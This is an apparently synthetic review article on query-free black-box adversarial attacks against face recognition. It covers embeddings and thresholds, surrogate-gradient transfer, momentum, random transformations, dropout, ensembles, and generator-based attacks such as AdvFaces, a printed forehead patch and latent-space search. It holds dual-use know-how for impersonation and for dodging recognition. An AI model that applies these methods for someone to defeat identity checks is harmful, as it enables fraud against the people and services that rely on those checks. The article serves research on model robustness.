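# Query-free black-box attacks on face recognition using generative models, and their limits

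## Face recognition and the attacker who cannot query it

In a query-free attack on face recognition, the attacker tries to make a face image that a recognition system will misread, without ever sending that system a test image. The attacker may want the system to mistake one person for another, or to miss a person it has on file. Such images are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer while a human viewer notices little wrong. Much of the work on faces uses generative models, which learn from large photo collections to produce new pictures, because they can change a face a great deal and the result still looks like a photograph. The attacker could be an impostor at an identity check, or someone who wants to post a holiday picture without a surveillance system linking it to their name.

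### From photograph to decision

A face recogniser turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares these lists rather than the pixels of the photographs. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that later attack papers often use as a test bed. Software locates five points on the face and uses them to produce a standard crop of 112 by 112 pixels. A deep neural network converts the crop into 512 numbers. The last step treats these numbers as a vector and rescales it to length 1, so that every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions and only the vector's direction matters.

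Recognisers then compare two faces by the angle θ between their embeddings. They usually work with the cosine of that angle, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, and their cosine typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√512, or 0.044. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses the squared distance between embeddings instead. For vectors of length 1, that distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so it carries the same information as the cosine.

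Training gives the directions their meaning. While the network learns, it has an extra final layer that holds one vector of length 1 for each person in the training set (about 85,000 people in the larger ArcFace set, with 5.8 million images). Each vector acts as a centre for that person's photographs. For a photograph of person y, the network tries to make this quantity small:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

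Here θ_y is the angle to the person's own centre, the sum runs over everybody else's centres, s is a fixed scale of 64, and m is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the photograph count as further from its own centre than it is, and the network can only compensate by packing each person's photographs more tightly. After training, the engineers discard the final layer and keep the part that produces embeddings, so the recogniser can handle people who were never in the training set.

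The last component is a threshold, the similarity above which the recogniser treats two faces as the same person. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, put the usual limit at an angle of 70 degrees or less, which means a cosine of about 0.342 or more. Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widen the angles between pictures of the same person, so the best threshold varies between collections of photographs. Commercial services tend to return a confidence score instead of the cosine. Kim and colleagues report that Amazon's CompareFaces service has a default threshold of 0.8 and a recommended threshold of 0.99 for law enforcement, neither of which is a cosine value.

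The usefulness of a threshold depends on its false match rate (FMR), the share of pairs of different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts. Many attack papers call this the false acceptance rate (FAR). On IJB-C, a large public test set, Deng and colleagues set the threshold so that their recogniser accepted one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and it then accepted 95.6% of pairs of the same person. A stricter threshold would have reduced false matches but rejected more pairs of the same person.

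All of this describes verification, where the recogniser compares two images and answers yes or no. Identification compares one image with a whole gallery and returns the person whose embedding is nearest, often only if it falls within a threshold. At an FMR of one in a million, a search through a million strangers will produce one false match on average. In the ArcFace experiments, a smaller version of the recogniser was tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 5,749 people. Its embeddings of photographs were 28 degrees from their own person's centre on average, and each person's centre was about 67 degrees from that of the nearest other person, so a 70-degree threshold would accept that other person as a match.

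An attacker may want the recogniser to match the altered image to a chosen target person (impersonation) or to fail to match it to the person it shows (dodging). In verification, dodging means pushing the similarity of a genuine pair below the threshold. In identification, Xiao and colleagues count any wrong name as a success. Impersonation is harder because the embedding has to land near one particular point, whereas in dodging it can land almost anywhere else on the sphere.

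Papers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack images that reach their goal at the stated threshold, but the goal differs between papers. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested a printed forehead patch called GaP and counted the pairs whose similarity fell below the threshold, so theirs is a dodging rate. Kim and colleagues, who study impersonation, count an image only if it matches the target person and also shows an attribute the attacker picked beforehand, such as a different gender. Baselines matter too. On LFW, GaP reached 86.4% against FaceNet, a recogniser not used to design it, while a forehead cut from a photograph of an unrelated person reached 68.2% with no optimisation, and a plain grey rectangle reached 15.9%. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the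 goal, the threshold and a crude attack's score for comparison.

### What the attacker can get out of the recogniser

An attacker with white-box access, the fullest kind, has the network's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show which direction to change each pixel to raise or lower the similarity. Any lesser access is black-box.

A black-box attacker may still receive similarity scores, and GaP's search uses only these. It starts from a blank patch, tries a batch of 32 random smudges, queries an ArcFace model for the similarity score after each, keeps the smudge that lowers the score most, and repeats. The paper gives the number of queries as about 10,000 in one place and about 20,000 in another.

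Other systems return only a yes or a no. Each answer carries far less information than a score, since most small changes to an image don't change the answer, and the attacker has to search for the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Kim and colleagues call withholding scores the obvious defence against their own attack, but add that it may break European rules that give people a right to an explanation. That is their reading of the law, and a service could presumably explain a decision without publishing a score for every comparison.

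In all the query attacks described so far, each query depends on the previous response. A non-adaptive attacker instead fixes all the queries in advance. Kim and colleagues report success rates above 93% against CompareFaces at its default threshold after one batch comparing the target person with 100 reference faces. Those 100 comparisons don't include a calibration step, in which the attacker obtains scores for all 4,950 pairs of reference faces. The attacker does this once per service and can reuse the scores for every target person. Non-adaptive access is not strictly weaker than yes-or-no access, because these queries return scores.

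The attacker with the least access gets nothing back from the target before the final attempt. Xiao and colleagues call this the query-free setting, and describe it a little loosely as ruling out an "excessive" number of queries; strictly, it allows none. The attacker usually works on a surrogate, another recogniser they have access to, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another.

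These levels describe an attacker's access to a particular recogniser, so a single attack can fall under two of them. GaP is score-based with respect to ArcFace, because it uses ArcFace's scores to guide its search, and query-free with respect to FaceNet, which was used only to measure the result.

### Why queries may be out of reach

The reason papers give most readily is that commercial services limit how fast a customer may send requests. Kaznacheev and colleagues list limits for three of these services. Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* confirms the figures for Azure. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* gives ranges that match those listed for Rekognition, and a third-party list, AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, assigns the top rate of 100 requests a second to face comparison. Kaznacheev and colleagues seem to have misread their source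 for Face++, a Chinese provider. They give about 3 queries a second as the starting point for commercial plans, but Face++'s *Free Policy* gave that rate for the free key, with no cap on total use. A later notice replaced the uncapped free use with a monthly allowance.

| Service | Limit according to Kaznacheev and colleagues | Limit on the provider's page | Time for 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
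| Azure Face, free | 20 a minute | 20 a minute | about 17 hours |
| Azure Face, paid | 10 a second per resource | the same, with a ceiling of 200 a second per region | about 33 minutes on one resource |
| Amazon Rekognition, detecting or comparing faces | 25–100 a second | 25–100 a second, by region | 3 to 13 minutes |
| Amazon Rekognition, linking faces to stored users | 5 a second | 5 a second | does not apply |
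| Face++, free | shared pool | 500 comparisons a month | 40 months |

The last column, calculated by simple division, weakens the argument from rate limits. A paying Amazon customer could send every query GaP needs in minutes, and both Amazon and Microsoft consider requests for higher limits. Even the free Face++ allowance covers a batch of 100 comparisons, although the calibration step would take ten months there.

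Records are probably the bigger deterrent. Customers query a commercial service from an account, which leaves a trail. Microsoft asks anyone who wants a higher limit to review their call history first, and Face++ restricts addresses that register several accounts to exploit the free tier. Thousands of near-identical faces in a row also make an unusual pattern. Kim and colleagues point out that defenders have methods to detect adaptive queries, although one of the two works they cite is about speaker verification, so the evidence for face services is partly indirect.

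A person who wants to protect a posted photograph needs a query-free attack because surveillance operators do not let the public query their recognisers; speed and secrecy matter little. The person may not know which recogniser the operator runs, and the photograph will still be online when the operator replaces that recogniser with a newer one. They have to finish altering the image before posting it, and they never learn whether the protection worked.

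### Small changes and large ones

Early adversarial attacks made changes too small to see, using a norm to define "small" precisely. The most common choice, the L∞ norm, measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. With ε set to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the altered picture looks much like the original with faint noise. The constraint is easy to state and check, and it guarantees that the person in the picture still looks the same.

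Adversarial patches lift the numerical limit on pixel changes in one region. The attacker can completely repaint that region, such as a pair of glasses or the forehead, but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. An unrestricted adversarial face drops the limit over the whole image. Skin tone, jaw shape and make-up can all change, as long as the result looks like a natural photograph of a face.

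That freedom makes an attack harder to define. If any natural face is allowed, an unaltered photograph of the target person is a perfect impersonation, though nobody would call it an attack on the recogniser. An unrestricted attack therefore needs a second condition, which depends on its purpose. Someone protecting a posted photograph wants friends to still recognise the face while the recogniser's similarity score drops. Kim and colleagues want the reverse, a face that looks like somebody else to a human viewer but still matches the target person. They enforce this through the attribute requirement in their ASR, which automatic classifiers check. This test can show that a face generated to match a man is classified as a woman's, but not that his friends would fail to recognise him in it. Norm-bounded attacks didn't need a separate check of what people see, because the bound already limited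 how much the image could change.

### The generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and scores how real each one looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to raise its images' scores, until the generated faces are hard to distinguish from photographs. The list of numbers is a point in the generator's latent space, where nearby points give similar faces. An attacker can therefore search this space for a useful face instead of altering pixels. Each step changes a feature such as eye colour or eyebrow thickness, and the picture tends to remain a face.

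StyleGAN, which researchers at Nvidia published in 2018, is the GAN most often used in face attacks, and it has three latent spaces. The random input, usually 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve, is a point in Z. A small network converts it into another list of 512 numbers, a point in W, where separate traits such as age or a smile line up better with separate directions. The generator uses this list at each of its layers (18 of them for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels). The early layers set pose and head shape, and the late ones set colour and fine texture. In the extended space W+, each layer gets its own list, which makes 9,216 numbers in all. W+ can reproduce a real photograph much more closely than W can, which is a strong advantage for an attacker who starts from a real source face. But it also contains many combinations that never came up in training, and some of these produce strange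 faces. Xiao and colleagues describe the same tension in general terms, saying that the search space needs enough capacity to fool the surrogate and enough regularity that the result carries over to other recognisers.

Diffusion models generate a face gradually. Engineers train one by adding random noise to photographs, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely, and teaching a network to estimate the noise in each. To make a new image, they start with pure noise and have the network remove a little at a time, typically over some tens of steps. Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, does this on a compressed version of the image. A separate network compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid with 48 times fewer numbers, the diffusion network denoises the grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. An existing photograph can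 be edited by adding a moderate amount of noise and then denoising it, which changes the details but largely preserves the pose and lighting. The attacker can steer the face towards a chosen embedding at every denoising step. Generating an image takes many passes through the network, whereas a GAN needs one.

### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, photographs of the source face and the target person have a similarity of 0.05, as one would expect of two strangers, and their embeddings are close to a right angle apart. For simplicity, the example assumes that the attacker's surrogate and an unseen recogniser both give this similarity and both use a threshold of 0.35.

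The attacker searches a generator's latent space for a face that the surrogate places near the target person, and stops at an image that scores 0.62, well above the surrogate's threshold. The unseen recogniser scores the same image 0.28, below its threshold, and rejects it. The angle between the image and the target falls from 87 degrees to 52 on the surrogate, but only to 74 on the unseen recogniser, which accepts nothing beyond about 70.

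About 40% of the gain in similarity transferred to the unseen recogniser, where similarity rose by 0.23, compared with 0.57 on the surrogate. ASR does not capture this partial transfer, because it counts the image as a success against the surrogate and a failure against the unseen recogniser. If the operator had chosen a threshold of 0.25, the same image would have succeeded against both, but the operator would also have mistakenly accepted more strangers who were not attacking the system. The attacker has seen only the surrogate's similarity score of 0.62.

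## Why most attacks need another model's gradients

To raise a similarity score to 0.62, as in that example, an attacker has to know which of the many possible changes to a face will help. In nearly every published method, that knowledge comes from the gradients of a surrogate model.

### The objective

Most attacks that use a generator solve some version of one problem. Write G for the generator, F for the surrogate and x_t for a photograph of the target person. The attacker looks for the latent code z that makes this quantity as large as possible:

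cos( F(G(z)), F(x_t) ) − λ·R(z)

The first term is the surrogate's similarity score between the generated face and the target person. R(z) is a penalty for unnatural faces, for example the distance between z and the code of the source face, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For dodging, the attacker replaces x_t with another photograph of the source person and minimizes the similarity. Attacks that alter pixels directly keep the first term but replace R with a norm bound.

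An older approach, borrowed from image classification, aims at a label instead of an embedding. It uses the final layer that engineers normally discard after training, and alters the image to make the surrogate label it as one of the people in its training set. The target person is usually not among them, so the attacker uses whichever training identity the surrogate assigns to the target's photograph. Zhong and Deng (2020) compared the two approaches in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*. They paired each of 100 source faces with each of 100 target photographs, for 10,000 impersonation attempts, and limited changes to any pixel value to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their four recognisers had the same network design but different training photographs, and each served as the surrogate for the other three. Averaged over the twelve pairings, images aimed at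 an embedding fooled the unseen recogniser 27.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for images aimed at a label.

The thresholds behind these percentages are less reliable than they look. Zhong and Deng set them to give an FMR of one in 1,000 on LFW's standard test, which has 3,000 pairs of different people, so each threshold depends on about three pairs.

### Where the chain breaks

Let x = G(z) be the generated image, e = F(x) its embedding, e_t the target person's embedding and s the cosine between the two. The chain rule from calculus then gives the effect of a small change in z on the similarity:

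∂s/∂z = (∂x/∂z)ᵀ · (∂e/∂x)ᵀ · (∂s/∂e)

Software evaluates this product from right to left. The last factor, e_t − s·e, is the part of the target embedding perpendicular to the current one, and it gives a direction on the sphere of embeddings.

The middle factor describes how each of the 512 numbers in the embedding responds to each of the 37,632 values in a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Written out in full, it would be a table of about 19 million entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, avoids building this table by carrying the direction back through the network one layer at a time. It gives the attacker one number per pixel value, measuring how much a small increase in that value would raise the similarity.

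The first factor comes from the generator. Backpropagating through the generator converts the pixel gradients into one number for each coordinate of z. Any cropping or shrinking between the generator and the surrogate must also be differentiable. The attacker moves z slightly in the resulting direction, generates a new face and repeats the process.

With an unseen recogniser, the attacker can still compute the generator's factor of the gradient but not the other two. The attacker can't backpropagate through the recogniser without its weights. The target person's embedding is also unknown, because each recogniser learns to arrange faces on the sphere in its own way, so a direction that represents a person in one network has no particular meaning in another.

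An attacker with access to similarity scores could estimate the gradient slowly, by nudging each coordinate of z separately and recording the change in the score. This takes 513 comparisons per step for a code of 512 numbers and 9,217 in StyleGAN's W+ space. A query-free attacker has no scores, so they must use a surrogate's gradients in place of the target's and hope that the two recognisers respond to a face in similar ways.

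Backpropagating through the generator can also be difficult, especially if it is a diffusion model. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes the problem for diffusion-based face swappers, which often run for more than 50 denoising steps. Backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory, and the gradients may vanish or explode. For that reason, its experiments used only GAN-based models as surrogates for the competing attacks.

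### What "white-box" refers to

Papers apply "white-box" to three different kinds of access, and a query-free attack can truthfully carry the label in two of them.

In the simplest case, the attacker computes gradients on the recogniser under attack. The attacker has its weights, so all three factors are exact and the attack doesn't have to transfer to another model. Success rates close to 100% are normal in this setting, but they are very weak evidence of how the attack would perform on recognisers the attacker has never had access to.

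The term "white-box" often describes only an attack's access to its surrogate models. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation attack that uses a diffusion model, is white-box towards three surrogates and black-box towards the recogniser it targets. Query-free attacks are usually set up this way.

The remaining use concerns timing. Some attackers train a generator to produce adversarial faces and need gradients only during that training; afterwards the generator turns a new photograph into an attack image in a single pass. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) lists AdvFaces, an attack of this type, as "semi-white-box". That label leaves open which recogniser supplied the gradients. If it was the attacked one, the attacker needed full access to it at some point. If it was a surrogate, the attack is query-free like any other transfer attack, and the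 attacker has merely done the gradient work in advance. (Inversion models, which turn an embedding back into a face, also shift most of the work to an earlier training stage.)

### Overfitting the surrogate

Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. The boundaries are not identical, however, and each network has small regions of inputs where it gives an answer that no other network would give. An optimiser guided only by the surrogate's score can easily end up in one of these regions.

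*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares this to training a model. The image corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and success on an unseen network to performance on new data. The experiments used 1,000 test images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects and animals, and changed each pixel by at most 16. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a single large gradient step fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the unseen Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Ten small steps fooled the surrogate every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time, so the attack that fitted the surrogate more closely transferred less well.

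The old rule that repeated steps hurt transfer is unreliable for face impersonation. In Zhong and Deng's experiments, about 13 small steps transferred better than a single step, with average success rates of 27.8% and 13.1%, and the single step did better in only two of the twelve pairings. The extra steps could still overfit to the surrogate, though. When Zhong and Deng raised the number of steps from 13 to 1,500, the distance to the target person kept shrinking on the surrogate, but success on the other recognisers hardly changed.

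One way to limit the damage is to restrict the search to faces a generator can produce, so Xiao and colleagues optimise a latent vector instead of pixels. The remedies below can work with or without a generator, but their reported gains come from tests on small pixel changes and may not be as large for latent codes.

### Momentum

The plain attack uses only the newest gradient at each step. Near one of the surrogate's odd pockets that gradient can swing from one direction to another, and the image follows it in. Dong and colleagues keep a running total of past gradients instead:

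g_new = μ·g_old + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Here ∇J is the current gradient. Dividing it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps a step with a large gradient from dominating the others. The number μ controls how much earlier gradients count. The attacker then changes the image according to g_new.

On ImageNet, momentum raised the attack's success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% without lowering it on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues also checked that successive changes to the image pointed in more similar directions than without momentum, as their explanation requires. Their second explanation is that steadier steps add up instead of cancelling out, so the final image differs more from the original overall, even though no pixel changes by more than the limit. Part of the gain could then come from a stronger perturbation, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

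The gain was smaller for faces. In Zhong and Deng's twelve pairings, momentum raised the average from 27.8% to 39.1%. The relative gain was largest where transfer had been worst. One pairing went from 5.0% to 14.5%, while the strongest rose only from 66.0% to 66.6%. Newer optimisers still build on momentum, including the one in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

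### Random transformations

Attacks that use momentum still compute every gradient on the same picture in the same position, so the image can come to depend on exactly how its pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by, at some steps, randomly resizing the image and padding its edges before the surrogate processes it, then backpropagating through the transformation. An image that still works after many random resizings can't depend on one alignment. The idea came from defenders, who had used random resizing to disrupt adversarial images.

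With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the transformations alone raised success on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding them to the momentum attack raised it from 36.6% to 63.9%, and the surrogate still misclassified 99.9% of the images. Both starting rates are well below the 22.8% and 48.8% that Dong and colleagues report for the same two networks, although the pixel limits were almost equal (15 and 16). The papers used different test images and step sizes, so a gain measured within one paper is more informative than a difference between two papers' success rates.

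When Zhong and Deng combined momentum with random shifts, rotations and rescaling of the face images, the average over the twelve pairings rose to 78.7%, from 39.1% with momentum alone. Adding random noise to the pixels did little. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust, meaning trained to resist adversarial images. Earlier papers had treated such transformations as broadly helpful however the surrogate was trained.

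### Dropout in the surrogate

Random transformations vary only the picture, whereas Zhong and Deng's own method, DFANet, varies the surrogate. At every step it sets a random selection of the convolutional layers' outputs to zero. Engineers normally use this technique, called dropout, in training to stop a network relying on a few of its units. Here it means that the attacker computes each gradient on a slightly different, slightly damaged version of the surrogate. With too little dropout the versions are nearly identical, and with too much they no longer recognise faces and their gradients become useless. The best amount differed between network designs.

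| Attack on the surrogate | Average success without dropout | Average success with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain small steps | 27.8% | 63.5% |
| With momentum | 39.1% | 85.2% |
| With momentum and random transformations | 78.7% | 88.3% |

Across the same twelve pairings, random transformations add about 40 percentage points to the momentum attack's average without dropout, but only 3 with it. The two remedies overlap because both stop the attack from exploiting one fixed combination of picture and network.

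The runs with dropout in this comparison had 1,500 steps, whereas the results without dropout are identical to those of the earlier run with about 13. This probably makes little difference for the plain attack, because its success didn't improve with more steps. It could matter in the bottom row, because the attack with random transformations does benefit from more steps, and Zhong and Deng don't clearly say how many steps it used here. In their separate test of step counts, the version with dropout did worse at 13 steps and did better only later, which supports a real but slower gain from dropout.

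Dropout also removed only part of the difference between network designs. Attacks made on a small network, MobileNet, succeeded against the much larger Inception-ResNet 4.2% of the time in their plain form and 64.8% with every remedy applied. Between two closely related designs, the success rate reached 99.7%.

### Several surrogates at once

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as any of these remedies. In the plain attack, a surrogate trained on the VGGFace2 photographs transferred at 50.7% on average and one trained on CASIA-WebFace at 7.8%. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because Zhong and Deng took their target people from VGGFace2, and a recogniser trained on those people could represent them unusually well. When they kept the photographs fixed and varied the training objective, an ArcFace surrogate transferred worst, at about 10%, while one trained with triplet loss, which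 compares faces in threes, reached about 49%. Yet ArcFace was the best of four surrogates against a face swapper in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, so an attacker who can't test the result has no reliable way to pick the right surrogate.

Using an ensemble of surrogates reduces the dependence on which one is chosen, because a change that fools three networks is less likely to exploit a quirk of one. Dong and colleagues averaged the raw class scores of three ImageNet networks and achieved an 87.9% success rate against an unseen Inception v3, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Both attacks used momentum. Averaging the networks' losses instead gave 81.9%.

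Face recognisers don't share a list of classes, so the attacker can't average class scores in this way. Zhong and Deng instead compute the distance to the target person separately in each surrogate's embedding space and combine the gradients. They tested such ensembles on Face++ at three of the provider's own thresholds. The attacks succeeded 80.5% to 86.5% of the time at an FMR of one in 1,000, and 51.9% to 68.5% of the time at one in 100,000. Dropout added about 2 to 5 percentage points. They didn't test attacks made with only one surrogate on Face++, so these figures don't show how much the ensemble helped. The three models in each ensemble also had the same network design and training photographs and differed only in their training objective, so they may have shared many weaknesses.

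*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark tests, confirms that combining surrogates helps and finds that fine-tuning them first helps further. It warns against ranking different kinds of remedy, since an attacker can use them together. It also warns that some researchers test images with unrounded pixel values, although a real attacker has to save the image as a PNG or JPG file, which rounds them.

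Researchers keep looking for easier ways to vary the surrogate in attacks on face recognition. The 2026 survey describes Diverse Parameters Augmentation, in which the attacker trains surrogates from different starting weights and saves several versions of each during training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) still attributes poor transfer to overfitting to a particular architecture, and lists ensembles and input transformations as the established remedies.

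### Searching without gradients

The GaP forehead patch shows that an attacker can do without the surrogate's weights. Instead of gradients, Kaznacheev and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 similarity scores from an ArcFace model. They scored each candidate patch on two photographs of the same person so that it would not fit one photograph too closely. The patch is symmetric, so the search only has to find half of it. The search periodically restarts from a blank patch and keeps the best result. The attack uses no generative model, and its goal is dodging.

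On ArcFace, GaP reached 80.7% on the LFW photographs, against 5.7% for the forehead of an unrelated person. On FaceNet, the figures were 86.4% and 68.2%. Optimisation therefore gained 75 points on ArcFace, which supplied the scores, and 18 on FaceNet, which didn't. Much of GaP's apparent transfer to FaceNet must come from FaceNet's sensitivity to anything odd on the forehead.

That 18-point gain looks fragile in the design tests. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour, success on FaceNet dropped to 58.2%, below the rate for the unoptimised forehead. It was 68.5% without the symmetry and 68.7% without the restarts, both about the same as the unoptimised forehead. In these variants, 58% to 70% of the images still fooled ArcFace, so most of what the search found was specific to ArcFace. GaP can therefore overfit its surrogate even though it uses no gradients.

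They also printed the patch and filmed ten volunteers wearing it. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the comparison photographs, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Without an error rate for the same people with bare foreheads, or with the unrelated forehead, it's hard to say how many of these errors the pattern itself caused.

Latent-HSJA, from *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022), needs no surrogate model but does query the attacked model. It uses an encoder network to find StyleGAN2 latent codes for a photograph of the target person and for a source face. The search starts at the target person's code, which the attacked model already accepts, and moves towards the source face's code while staying in the region the model accepts. Latent-HSJA is a decision-based attack because it needs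 only the model's top answer to each query, but it uses up to 20,000 queries, so it is not query-free.

The success rate is always 100% because every intermediate image has to keep the target person's label. The useful measure is how closely the final face resembles the source face, for which Na and colleagues used a similarity score from another recogniser. They compared their method with the same search carried out on pixels, using both to attack a classifier that could identify 307 people.

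| Queries to the attacked model | Similarity to the source face, latent search | Similarity to the source face, pixel search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

The generator puts the latent search well ahead of the pixel search at first, because a move in latent space changes whole features while the picture remains a face. Later the generator limits the latent search, and the pixel search overtakes it. The comparison also favours the latent search, whose scores measure the distance to the generator's reconstruction of the source face rather than to the original photograph, so any likeness lost in the reconstruction isn't counted.

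These images may transfer poorly. Another recogniser still gives them a similarity of 0.819 to the source face, so the change of identity may be largely confined to the attacked classifier. Na and colleagues did not test transfer, but with permission they ran the attack five times on Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, where the average similarity to the source face was lower, at 0.694. Five runs show that the attack can work there but are too few to estimate how often it would.

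### Changing a face without guidance

An attacker could also use a generator to change the face as much as possible, without using a recogniser. Researchers at the cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2026) tried something similar for a conference demonstration. They used generative AI tools to make people in portrait photographs look older or younger, sometimes so much that human observers took them for somebody else. An open-source face recognition library still matched the altered pictures to the originals in all 10 test cases.

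Kaspersky says that this was not a large-scale study. Zero failures in 10 independent cases are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The company's account gives no similarity scores or threshold, so readers can't tell how far the matches were from the threshold. Kaspersky also tested only one library and one kind of edit. Ageing tools try to keep the person recognisable, which makes them a poor choice for dodging. A crude, unguided change sometimes works, as shown by the unrelated forehead that often defeated FaceNet. Still, the 10 cases illustrate that a change can look large to a person and be small in the directions a recogniser measures.

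An unguided impersonation attack's chance of success follows from the FMR. If a recogniser wrongly accepts one in 1,000 strangers, about one in 1,000 randomly generated faces should match a given target. Na and colleagues saw an easier version of this with their classifier, which had to assign one of 307 names to every face. A thousand random StyleGAN faces produced 183 of the names. A query-free attacker can generate thousands of faces just as easily but never learns which one matched. To choose among them, the attacker needs a recogniser's scores, and if those come from a surrogate, the attack again relies on transfer.

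## Generators trained to attack, makeup transfer and attribute edits

Training a generator against a surrogate model in advance avoids computing gradients for each new image. The first such generators made faint changes to a face's pixels. Later ones apply makeup, recolour hair or add a moustache, though some methods return to tuning each image separately.

### AdvFaces

In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) trained a GAN whose generator takes a photograph of a face instead of random numbers. For impersonation, it also takes a photograph of the target person. The generator outputs a mask, a grid of values to add pixel by pixel to the source photograph. The attack image is x + G(x), where x is the source photograph and G(x) is the mask.

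Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_GAN + λ_i·L_identity + λ_p·L_perturbation

The GAN loss comes from a discriminator trained to tell altered photographs from untouched ones, so it favours masks that leave the face looking real. The identity loss trains the generator to fool the surrogate. For dodging, it is the surrogate's similarity score between the original photograph x and the altered one, x + G(x). For impersonation, it is 1 minus the score between x + G(x) and the target person's photograph. The perturbation loss is max(ε, ‖G(x)‖₂), where ‖G(x)‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of the mask's values, so it penalises an increase in the mask's size only above ε.

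Deb and colleagues describe ε as a minimum size for the mask, but the loss is flat below ε and so can't enforce one. It doesn't enforce a maximum either, because a strong identity loss can outweigh the penalty. In practice the penalty kept the changes small and concentrated them on the eyebrows, eyes and nose. AdvFaces is a forerunner of the unrestricted attacks because, although it still penalises large changes, its discriminator already checks whether the face looks natural. The unrestricted attacks drop the limit on size and depend on that check.

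Deb and colleagues call their setting "semi-whitebox" because the attack uses gradients only during training. All of these gradients came from FaceNet, so in the table below only the results on the other four recognisers are query-free. They trained the generator on 494,414 photographs from CASIA-WebFace and tested it on LFW, with every threshold set at an FMR of one in 1,000. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps on the pixels of each image.

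| Recogniser | Dodging, AdvFaces | Dodging, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (the surrogate) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 20.9% | 76.8% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 99.3% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 19.5% |
| Commercial recogniser A | 83.0% | 18.7% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Commercial recogniser B | 60.7% | 1.5% | 19.9% | 12.5% |

For impersonation, AdvFaces did no better on FaceNet, its surrogate, than on recognisers it wasn't trained against. About four in five of its images failed even on FaceNet, so poor transfer can't explain its low success rate. PGD did well on FaceNet but lost most of its success on other recognisers. The likely reason for the difference is that PGD can exploit FaceNet's quirks separately for each image, whereas a generator has to learn one rule that works across half a million photographs.

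The dodging comparison is somewhat biased towards AdvFaces. Deb and colleagues ran PGD with code written for impersonation, so it moved each face towards a random other person, when moving it away from the original would have been enough. But AdvFaces changed the pictures far less. Its dodging images scored 0.95 on structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, against 0.29 for PGD. AdvFaces also took about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with nearly 12 for PGD.

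### Visible edits and many targets

Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, removed the limit on the size of the perturbation. They started from StarGAN, a GAN that takes a photograph and a label such as "blond hair" and returns the same face with that feature. They added an attack loss to StarGAN's usual losses and trained the generator to change hair colour, apply heavy makeup or add glasses. The attacked models were classifiers that chose among 10 or 100 celebrities, so the attack loss uses class scores instead of embeddings. It falls as the target person's score overtakes the highest of the other scores. Each target person needed a separate generator.

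About 90% of the images fooled the classifier that supplied the gradients. The transfer rate between two classifiers with different network designs was 22% to 38%. The abstract gives a black-box rate of about 80%, but that attack uses distillation, which requires querying the attacked model to train a copy on its outputs. The query-free rates also come from an easier task than impersonation in verification, because a classifier's output is always one of its known names, with no option for an unknown face. Chance doesn't explain these rates, though, since they were slightly higher on average with 100 names than with 10.

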